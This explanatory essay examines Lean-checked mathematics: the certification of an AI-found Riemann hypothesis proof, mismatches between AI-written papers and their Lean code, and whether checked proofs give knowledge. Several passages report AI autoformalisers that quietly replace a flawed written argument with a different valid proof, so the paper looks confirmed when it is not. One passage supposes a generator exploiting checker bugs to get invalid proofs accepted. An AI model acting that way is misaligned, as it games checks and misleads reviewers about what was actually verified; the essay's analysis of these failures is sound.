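The exported file contains no programs that can run, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with the kernels that read it. The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but according to Maier, that run and the last stage of Comparator's were still going the next morning. The unfinished runs left a small gap in the evidence, because the official kernel had by then accepted every compiled file separately and no kernel had rejected anything.

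### What the communities did not certify

The joint statement covers Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems, including the corresponding statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Newspapers and mathematicians often call this extension the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland points out that the name here covers only Dirichlet L-functions, while many mathematicians use it for much broader families. The four theorems also passed the kernel checks and con-leche's comparison, but the communities didn't vouch for their formal statements as they did for the main one.

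The certification isn't peer review either. ScienceNet.cn's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for the problem requires formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance. The communities also left explaining the new ideas to other mathematicians, and their checks don't cover the unpublished written version, which is more than 250,000 pages long.

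Most people will rely on the reports of those who ran the checks, but Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for rechecking it. The fastest method needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on his machine. Someone who runs the check and reads Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, along with the definitions behind it, can be confident that the hypothesis is true without relying on Alpöge, Claude or anyone's account of how they found the proof.

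## Does a formal proof confirm the informal argument it was made from?

A formal proof confirms a theorem, but not necessarily the informal argument it was made from. AI systems now do much of the translation from informal to formal proof, called autoformalisation, and they often stop as soon as Lean accepts the result. If a system encounters a mistake in the written argument, it can prove the theorem another way. The theorem then has a valid proof, but the written argument is still unsound and reached a true conclusion by luck.

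Here is an invented example. A model has to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd number n, and it writes:

1. n² − 1 equals (n − 1)(n + 1).
2. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even.
3. The product of two even numbers is always divisible by 8.
4. So n² − 1 is divisible by 8.

Step 3 is false, since 2 × 2 is only 4. The mistake happens not to matter, because n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them must be divisible by 4, but the model doesn't mention this.

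A second system receives the theorem and the written proof and must produce Lean code that compiles. It can't prove step 3, so it instead writes n as 2k + 1, which turns n² − 1 into 4k(k + 1). Either k or k + 1 is even, so the result is divisible by 8, and the kernel accepts the proof. A reader who sees the original text labelled "checked in Lean" might trust step 3 and wrongly conclude that 6 × 10 is divisible by 8.

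### Finding a proof and translating a text

Bastounis and colleagues separate two tasks that people call autoformalisation: finding any formal proof of a statement already written in Lean, and translating a whole text while keeping the meaning of every definition, theorem and proof. Finding a proof shows that the theorem is true, but testing the written argument requires a faithful translation.

In one test, ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, received an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When asked to write the argument as a Lean proof, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative for these values of x.

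The model also replaced a correct argument with a different valid one, so Lean did not check the written proof. The theorem says that if A is a symmetric matrix (a square grid of numbers that mirrors itself across the diagonal), the diagonal entries of A² never have a negative sum. The written proof changes coordinates so that all the entries of A off the diagonal become zero, then adds up squares. The Lean proof skips the change of coordinates. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, d), it amounts to noticing that the sum is a² + 2b² + d².

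Bastounis and colleagues blame the stopping rule, under which the system revises its Lean code, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts the code. The procedure never checks whether the code follows the same reasoning as the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

A formal proof accepted by Lean is still some evidence for the written argument, because it rules out a false conclusion, which would have made the argument unsound. Suppose that 60% of a model's written proofs are sound and that half of the unsound ones reach true conclusions. Learning that a theorem is true then raises the chance that its written proof is sound from 60% to 75%. If 90% of the unsound proofs reach true conclusions, the chance rises only to about 63%.

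### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. A famous problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down within a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of blow-up for a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, the written paper is 166 pages long and the Lean code has more than 423,500 lines in 817 files.

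Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with the closest theorems in the Lean code, and neither matched. One estimate, in Lemma 8.6, bounds the derivatives of a differential equation's solution using the derivatives of F, a given function on one side of the equation. To control the solution's first m derivatives, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean theorem uses m + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it assumes more about F.

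The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both break F into waves whose frequencies k are pairs of whole numbers. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave by up to about |k|^m, and solving the equation multiplies it by up to one more factor of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|^(m+4), so the product is at most about 1/|k|³. The sum of 1/|k|^p over nonzero pairs of whole numbers converges for any p above 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose result that leaves 1/|k|⁴, which requires a fifth extra derivative. On this reasoning, the paper's stronger estimate also looks correct, although the Lean theorem doesn't establish it.

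The other estimate is a step towards showing that two solutions of a certain problem must have the same velocity. The paper's bound depends only on how large the difference between the two velocities is within a region, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference changes from place to place. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier version of that theorem and an extra derivative. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's estimate holds only at "almost every" moment.

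### What the mismatch means

Neither mismatch is a reason to doubt the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They conclude that the written proof needs the same review as any other paper. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift*, reported this as an error in the proof. But a formal proof can use a weaker lemma than the paper does if that lemma is strong enough for the steps that depend on it, which the kernel checks.

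Villatoro goes further than Bastounis and colleagues and doubts the theorem itself, arguing that one conceptual error anywhere in the Lean code would destroy the proof. This is wrong, because Lean's kernel checks that everything built on a lemma follows from it, even if the lemma doesn't mean what its author intended. A conceptual error can mislead readers about the theorem only if it is in the final statement or in a definition that the statement uses.

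He is also certain that OpenAI's AI wrote the paper after the Lean proof, because the paper omits key elements of the code. If his inference is right, the mistranslation happened in going from Lean to prose. OpenAI described the opposite order for ten results it had published earlier. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which covers those results, reports that a model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the results. In either order, someone still has to compare the paper with the code.

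OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to Bastounis and colleagues. In a description they quote, it presents the Lean files as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, and doesn't mention the arguments. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, has commented on mismatches in general. According to Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, he considers misstating a problem serious, but is less concerned about differences in how a proof is argued if the solution still stands. Kevin Buzzard's four questions on the Xena Project blog fit this view, since none is about whether the code follows the paper's argument.

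De Moura's position is right for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It doesn't help a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper, because Lean has checked only the version with m + 5 derivatives. That mathematician needs to check the written proof or use the weaker lemma.

Even a perfect translation of the paper into Lean would not settle a separate dispute over which problem OpenAI solved. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (September 2026), Howlett wrote that the proof seemed eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

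### Why no translator can be perfect

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit for texts that use a term without establishing that it refers to anything. They sum up the result by calling faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

Their example is a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials in a variable n and some other variables. The textbook sets one of them equal to zero and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists.

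If the polynomial is 2x − n, the equation has a solution only when n is even, so N is 1 and r is 1/2. If it is x + y − n, there is always a solution, such as x = n and y = 0, so N doesn't exist. Lean can still accept a translation, because its operation for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the remark becomes 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, which is true but not the textbook's intended meaning.

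A faithful translator would have to refuse this text, but no program can decide correctly in every case whether to refuse, because polynomial equations can encode the behavior of computer programs. For any program, there is a polynomial equation in n and nine other variables that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. N then exists only if the program runs forever on at least one input.

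Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, in every case, whether another program will stop on a given input. Even a device that solved it wouldn't be enough here. One could ask the device about input 0, then 1, then 2, but if the program stops on every input, the questions would never end. Bastounis and colleagues use more complicated definitions to make the problem harder than any fixed level of a standard scale of difficulty.

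The theorem assumes a translator that is never wrong and always either gives a faithful translation or reports that none is possible. It doesn't apply to a translator that can reply "I can't tell", and Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy system would often have to give that reply. Another option is to make the existence of N an explicit assumption in Lean, so that the statement becomes "if N exists, then the equation holds". Lean can prove this for every polynomial on the list. Arguably it isn't what the textbook says, because the textbook takes the existence of N for granted, but the reader can at least see the change.

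The impossibility theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't describe a typical paper. The halting problem has no general solution, yet programmers often prove that particular programs stop. Mathematicians normally prove that an object exists before they use it, or cite a known result that proves it does. Both Navier–Stokes mismatches arose because the Lean proof took a different route from the informal argument, not because a term was undefined. The theorem doesn't address differences of route.

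Bastounis and colleagues nevertheless use the theorem to argue that current systems, which guess a translation and check whether Lean accepts it, are bound to mistranslate. The theorem supports this only for systems that must handle every possible text. To find out how often translations of real papers are wrong, researchers have to check a sample of them.

### How often statements go wrong

Most of the evidence so far is about theorem statements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports on a 2025 benchmark for which models translated problems into Lean. An automated check of meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors among the rest. An automated check can also reject good translations, so these rejections don't show that most of the rejected translations were wrong.

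Common faults include leaving out part of a theorem, adding an assumption and restricting the theorem to special cases. Others are harder to see. In a formalisation from kinetic theory, the study of how large numbers of particles move, the statement referred to a class of test functions that, as defined, contained only the function that is zero everywhere. The statement was therefore trivially true. Lean had accepted it, but a human reviewer noticed the problem.

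In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote criticisms from the Lean community's chat. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy looked through these and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry material and found that the AI had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These are informal reports about parts of the project, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI systems, but those checks missed the problems.

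A later project shows why the share of code that compiles is a poor measure. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turned 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean projects, all of which compiled without placeholders. Experts then refined the results before the team released them as a dataset. The 100% success rate refers only to compiling, and Meta's flawed translations could also compile.

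### Three ways to check a translation

Experts can compare the formal statements with the paper. El Louadi found that for the ten results OpenAI published in August, this takes little reading but a lot of expertise. One result concerned a conjecture by Alain Connes about von Neumann algebras, which are used in quantum theory. El Louadi writes that the 223 lines of Lean are quick to read, but that judging whether they express Connes's conjecture takes a specialist fluent in Lean several days. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the field had checked the statements.

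Experts can do some of this work before anyone has a proof. In the Lean community's chat, Rute (2025) recommended writing challenge files, like those that Comparator uses, for many open problems. An AI system then can't adjust the statement to suit its proof, though the file may still misstate the problem. AI can help look for such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a model read each paper alongside its formal statement and looked for errors, without trying to prove anything.

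Another method is to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of formalised research in economics and computation, shows a reviewer the original statement, the Lean statement and an AI's back-translation side by side. The AI doesn't see the original paper, so it can't copy the intended meaning. The reviewer then records whether the statements match. Even so, errors in this step are the most common problem the project has found. In some cases, the Lean code assumed something it was supposed to prove.

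Back-translation can also hide a mistake. The misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture used Lean's subtraction, which stops at zero. An AI could translate it back as "p + q − n = 0", which looks right to anyone who assumes ordinary subtraction. For whole proofs, Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would still have to check that the back-translation is faithful and that its reasoning matches the original, which is as hard as the problem back-translation was meant to solve.

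The third method is to match the paper and the code item by item. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool called LeanTrail and argues for measuring progress by the definitions, lemmas and theorems in the paper being formalized. For the invented proof about n² − 1, this matching would show that the false step 3 has no counterpart in Lean. For the Navier–Stokes paper, it would pair Lemma 8.6 with a weaker theorem, and a careful reviewer would notice the extra derivative.

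Researchers can also score individual pairs automatically. One score, BEq+, compares a new formal statement with a reference version in Lean, but such a reference seldom exists for new research. Another, BPF, tests what follows from the formal statement. Volunteers used a similar idea when they derived Robin's inequality from a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

Item-by-item matching would be stronger if experts settled the formal statement of every lemma before the AI began looking for proofs. The AI could then no longer avoid step 3, and its failure to prove that step would expose the error. If Lean accepted a proof of every lemma, a reader would know that all the paper's intermediate claims were true. But the paper's reasoning between those claims could still differ from the formal proof's, as it did for the symmetric matrix, where the paper and the code had the same theorem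 and no lemmas to compare.

### HumanLean

In December 2026, Cole reported on HumanLean, a system from Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich for making AI-generated formal proofs easier to read and compare with papers. It adds the assumptions and outside results that a proof relies on. The group had found inconsistencies in publications from OpenAI and the company Axiom, and among 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases, the paper described a different method from the one in the code.

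A formal proof that differs from the informal argument still proves the theorem. This makes it a different problem from the 38 or so cases that Buzzard found, in which the Lean code didn't state the paper's main result and so left that result with no formal check at all. Cole's report treats the two as the same problem.

The group also formalised nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but nine papers are too few to show that mismatches are rare. Even if one paper in four had a mismatch, the chance of finding none in nine would be about 8%. The test also relied on reviewers noticing any mismatch, and it measured how faithfully the group could translate papers, not how well mistakes in other people's translations could be detected. To measure detection, researchers could plant known mismatches in faithful translations, then count how many of them reviewers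 find with HumanLean's help and how often they object to passages that match.

De Moura questions whether another AI tool is the right answer, but Bastounis and colleagues have some evidence that AI can help. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two Navier–Stokes estimates, it described the discrepancy in just over three minutes. However, they had told it which passage to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation. Finding the same discrepancies unprompted, in 166 pages and more than 400,000 lines of code, would be much harder.

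## Does a checked proof give knowledge if nobody understands it?

A kernel can accept a proof that nobody has read. Two days after Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the astrophysicist Angela Collier joked about it by claiming credit for a 250,000-page solution from her own "AI". She said that she didn't understand the solution and nobody could check it. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the blogger sunshowers (2026) objected that people can check the real proof, because formal systems are meant to separate a result's validity from anyone's understanding of it.

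Checking a proof by machine might show a reader that the theorem is true, why it is true, or that the system that found the proof reasons well. Each of these needs different evidence, and people who disagree about machine-checked proofs are often arguing about different ones.

### Justified, right and lucky

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge, because it may be true by luck. For example, someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right. Such cases can also occur in mathematics. A valid argument from true axioms can't lead to a falsehood, but mathematicians sometimes accept arguments that aren't valid. *Mathematical Gettier Cases and Their Implications* (Barton, 2022) collects examples.

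In 1992–93 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, wrote a paper that he and others used to develop motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and relied on it in their own work. Voevodsky found an error in it only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the subject while a colleague, Pierre Deligne, checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved. A weaker lemma was enough for every application, and he published a corrected argument in 2006. Until he found the error, people who relied on the main results had true beliefs and good reasons for them, but they were lucky that the results were true.

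Barton uses Silvia De Toffoli's term "simil-proof" for an argument that trained readers can check, that some have checked and accepted, and that meets the standards of its field. A simil-proof may be a real proof or may contain a mistake that everyone has missed.

Such mistakes are especially hard to find when the conclusion is true, because no contradiction with an established theorem will prompt people to look for an error. Zeilberger (2026) describes a small case of his own. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released formal versions of a set of papers, including one he had written in 2018. The formalisation exposed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. Zeilberger suspects that the referees missed the error because they believed the lemma, which was correct, and read the passage too quickly.

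### What a formal check removes

Barton distinguishes four kinds of luck in accepted proofs. A formal check deals with most of them:

| Kind of luck | What is wrong | What a formal check does |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | A step doesn't follow from earlier ones | The kernel rejects the step |
| Enthymematic | The author has unknowingly left out an important step | The kernel requires the step |
| Dependence | The proof relies on someone else's flawed proof | The kernel checks that proof too |
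| Origin | An axiom is false | The kernel accepts the axiom, but the reader can see that the proof uses it |

Mathematicians who rely on someone else's result can be right by luck even if they have made no mistake themselves. Max Dehn published a proof of a lemma in topology in 1910, another mathematician found a flaw in the proof in 1929, and a correct proof appeared only in 1957. Anyone who used the lemma in 1920 was relying on a true statement that nobody had proved. In Lean, a theorem that uses a lemma depends on the lemma's formal proof, and so on down to the axioms.

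Barton's example of luck in origin is Gottlob Frege, who derived the laws of arithmetic from axioms that Bertrand Russell then showed to be contradictory. The laws were true, but Frege's derivation could not support them. The same could happen in Lean only if its logic is also faulty. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares that logic with standard set theory plus the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (extremely large infinite sizes) exist. Earlier work had shown that if either system is free of contradictions, so is the other. Bresolin and Mamino show that the two also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A reader who trusts this set theory therefore has equally good grounds to trust Lean's logic on such statements.

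Formal checking adds two possible sources of luck. The formal statement may be wrong, as in Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture, or the checker may have a bug. Suppose that in July 2026 someone had used the kernel bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, readers would have had a justified true belief without a proof.

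Formal checking moves some of the luck out of a long proof and into the formal statement and its definitions, which are much easier to inspect. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a formal proof of a theorem behind a major result in quantum complexity theory. Language models wrote all the Lean code, but the team and an author of the original paper read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions. They could do this without reading the proof.

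### When the generator guesses

Mathema, who used a random calculator to find 12 × 13, fails global safety because he could easily have believed a wrong answer. Suppose he now divides the displayed number by 12 and believes it only if the result is 13. He then rejects every number except 156. The calculator's output is still random, but Mathema's method now includes a check that keeps him from believing wrong answers.

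A model and a kernel can work together in the same way. Let g be the share of the model's proofs that are valid and f the share of invalid proofs that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every valid proof, the share of accepted proofs that are valid is

g / (g + (1 − g)f).

Suppose that only one in 1,000 of the model's proofs is valid. If the checker accepts one in a million invalid proofs, 99.9% of the proofs it accepts are valid. If GPT-5.5 instead graded the same proofs in ordinary language, with the error rates it had on AdvancedMathBench, only about 0.3% of those it passed would be valid. Nobody knows how often Lean accepts an invalid proof, but this example shows that a strict checker can make up for a very poor generator.

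The generator can also affect f. If it searches for bugs in the checker and gets one in every 1,000 invalid proofs accepted, only about half of the accepted proofs are valid.

The generality problem returns here, because safety depends on how we describe the reader's method. "Believing what the model writes" is unsafe, while "believing what the model writes once a kernel has accepted it" may be safe. The second description fits a reader who would have withheld belief if the kernel had not accepted the proof. It doesn't fit someone who believes the main result of any paper that comes with Lean code, because the code may not state that result, as the Xena Project found for some of OpenAI's October papers. The results in those papers may all be true, but the kernel check would not have caught a false one if the code didn't state it.

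Safety may still not be enough for knowledge. In Roland and Cogburn's thought experiment, a benevolent demon makes Sam's broken calculator show only correct answers, yet Sam doesn't seem to know them. Lean's kernel is different because anyone who studies Lean's rules can see why a proof that follows them must be valid, while Sam has no idea why his calculator is right.

### Is it only an appeal to authority?

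Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing for Proofs and Prompts, believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes's method of accepting nothing until one has tried to doubt it and failed. For example, a reader can test the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points by trying to picture a line that meets it in three. The failed attempt convinces the reader. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but the reader doesn't go through the process of doubting and becoming convinced. Friedman therefore says he won't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

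If Friedman's standard applied to all mathematical knowledge, mathematicians would know far less than they think. Group theorists routinely use the classification of finite simple groups, although no single person knows the whole proof. Barton quotes the number theorist Emmanuel Kowalski, who often uses a theorem of Deligne's and has no doubt about it, but admits that he hasn't mastered the proof he relies on most. If Kowalski knows the theorem, relying on others can give knowledge. Friedman's standard makes more sense as a description of what it takes to convince oneself.

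Philosophers had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which says four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the theorem depends on evidence that the computer is reliable, so the theorem rests partly on an experiment.

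Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that a computer proof can give people a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge that rests on reasoning and not on observation. Someone working through a long proof has to remember having proved an earlier lemma, but they don't first have to test their memory. Their reason for believing the lemma is still its proof, which memory only preserves. Burge thinks a computer can play the same role as memory if it carries out reasoning that its users understand. Their knowledge isn't infallible, because they would lose their justification if they learned that the computer had malfunctioned.

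Other philosophers have extended Burge's argument to AI. Nobody can follow how a language model reaches its answers, so its answers alone give at most the kind of evidence that a good track record gives. But a person who understands a proof checker could say at any moment which inference it is checking and by which rule. When the checker accepts a proof, that person can know a priori that a valid proof exists and that the theorem is true, even if the proof came from an opaque model and is too long for anyone to read.

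The argument depends on how well the user understands the checker. It is easy to follow the kernel as it confirms that 2 + 2 = 4, but few people know how it handles nested definitions, where the July 2026 bug was. Most readers understand Lean only in outline and rely on experts for the rest, so their knowledge rests partly on testimony. They can still know the theorem. Even under Tymoczko's argument, people can know the four-colour theorem, but their knowledge is empirical. Whether such knowledge is a priori matters to the philosophy of mathematics, but someone who only wants to use the theorem doesn't need to settle the question.

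### Does an opaque model spoil the proof?

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, think that proofs by language models can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. To show that reliability isn't enough, they cite the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime. If the number is composite, each random trial has at least a three-quarters chance of detecting it. Enough trials can therefore make an error less likely than a mistake in an ordinary proof, but mathematicians still don't count the result as a proof.

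Tanswell and Berg's main objection is that a model learns from finitely many examples, which fit many different patterns. They borrow an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a function called "quus" that matches addition until the total exceeds some enormous number. A model may have learned quus instead of addition, however many sums it has got right. People also learn from finitely many examples, but Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and know from long experience that they rarely learn different patterns from the same examples.

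Tanswell and Berg don't think checking solves the problem. Mathematicians often judge a colleague's proof by its overall strategy and trust the author with routine passages, but a model can make a mistake anywhere, and its confident prose can make the mistake hard to see. Readers also find it hard to stay alert when mistakes are rare. Tanswell and Berg borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for this arrangement, in which the machine does the thinking and a person supports it. They add that a formal check doesn't help if a model has to translate the proof into Lean, because the translation may be wrong.

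This is a good objection to using Lean to test a written argument, and Bastounis and colleagues found translations that went wrong in this way. It is much weaker when people write the formal statement themselves and only need a proof of it. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who says that a model's unreliability doesn't matter in that case because the kernel checks the result. Their reply is about faulty translation, but Ringer's case doesn't involve translating a proof. Quus doesn't cause trouble there either, because the kernel uses Lean's own definition of addition and would reject a step that is correct for quus but wrong for addition. A model that used quus might fail to find a proof, but it could not get a false theorem accepted.

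Checking a proof with a kernel also differs from running the Miller–Rabin test in how it can fail. A composite number can pass several rounds of Miller–Rabin even when the program works perfectly, but a kernel accepts an invalid proof only if something has gone wrong, such as a bug or a hardware fault. Human readers likewise accept an invalid proof only when they make a mistake.

In Ringer's case, people still have to check the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes a division of labour in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. The reverse-centaur problem returns when the part left to the person is also long, as with the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions in Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups.

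### Knowing why

Someone can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that mathematicians mainly want proofs for the understanding they bring. They call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and they say it has epistemic value if it serves the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs. In their view, formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

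Correctness isn't sufficient to make a proof valuable, because a correct proof may settle a question that interests nobody or be impossible for anyone to understand. It isn't necessary either, because mistakes can be valuable. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* (1895) launched the field of algebraic topology but was full of errors. Correcting one false claim led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which inspired a century of research. The contradiction in Frege's system prompted decades of work on the foundations of mathematics.

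A checked proof can still give knowledge that a theorem is true. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that an incorrect proof can't justify anything by itself and that satisfactory justification ultimately needs a correct argument. Their claim is about what else proofs are good for. But they go further and say that an AI's proof has no value to mathematics unless it stimulates human mathematicians to engage with it.

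Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even if nobody understands its proof, as with the Miller–Rabin primality test. In 1990 Eric Bach showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every composite number n fails the test for some base no larger than 2(ln n)². If the hypothesis is true, a number that passes for all of these bases, at most about 106,000 for a 100-digit number, must therefore be prime. Alpöge's code includes a proof of this form of the hypothesis, although the Lean communities haven't vouched for its formal statement.

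Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. An unread formal proof can serve that purpose better than a beautiful proof with an undetected gap.

DeMillo and Lipton object that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed its proof, and that a proof a machine has verified but nobody can read bypasses this process. They first made this argument in 1979 with Alan Perlis. Such a proof conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified.

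A proof checker's yes-or-no result doesn't explain why a theorem is true, but readers need it to know whether the theorem is true, because mathematicians don't always catch errors in each other's proofs. They missed the error in Voevodsky's lemma for about six years, even though several groups had studied the paper. DeMillo and Lipton say that readers of a Lean-checked proof must trust the model that generated the argument. This is a mistake, because Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it.

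Their argument is stronger when it concerns definitions. Leonhard Euler's formula says that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula covers. If a formal definition wrongly included the frame, the formula would be false and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it, but the kernel couldn't determine which definition mathematicians ought to want.

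*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that mathematicians accept proofs through a social process but wrong about what that process would focus on. The check of the Riemann hypothesis supports this. Dozens of people compiled the code, ran kernels and compared statements. They still criticised one another's work, but they now focused on the proof's statement and the programs that checked it rather than on its steps.

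Formal checks can also help people who already understand a proof. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to verify a central theorem of his own field, condensed mathematics, because he was unsure of it. The community finished in July 2022. Scholze already understood the ideas, but the check gave him stronger grounds for confidence in the theorem.

### What acceptance shows about the system

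An accepted proof is weaker evidence that the system behind it reasons well than that the theorem is true. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and each needs a particular lemma out of ten. A system that picks lemmas at random and submits complete proofs has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of success each time. If the proof checker shows whether each step is correct, the system can find the same valid proof in at most 1,000 tries by testing the ten lemmas one by one at each step.

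Real proofs seldom come with such a convenient outline. The kernel checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful, and most valid steps lead nowhere. A system that finds a long proof by itself must therefore have some way of choosing promising steps other than blind guessing. To judge how well it chooses, an auditor would need information that the accepted proof doesn't contain: how many attempts failed, how much of the outline people supplied and how the system does on new problems.
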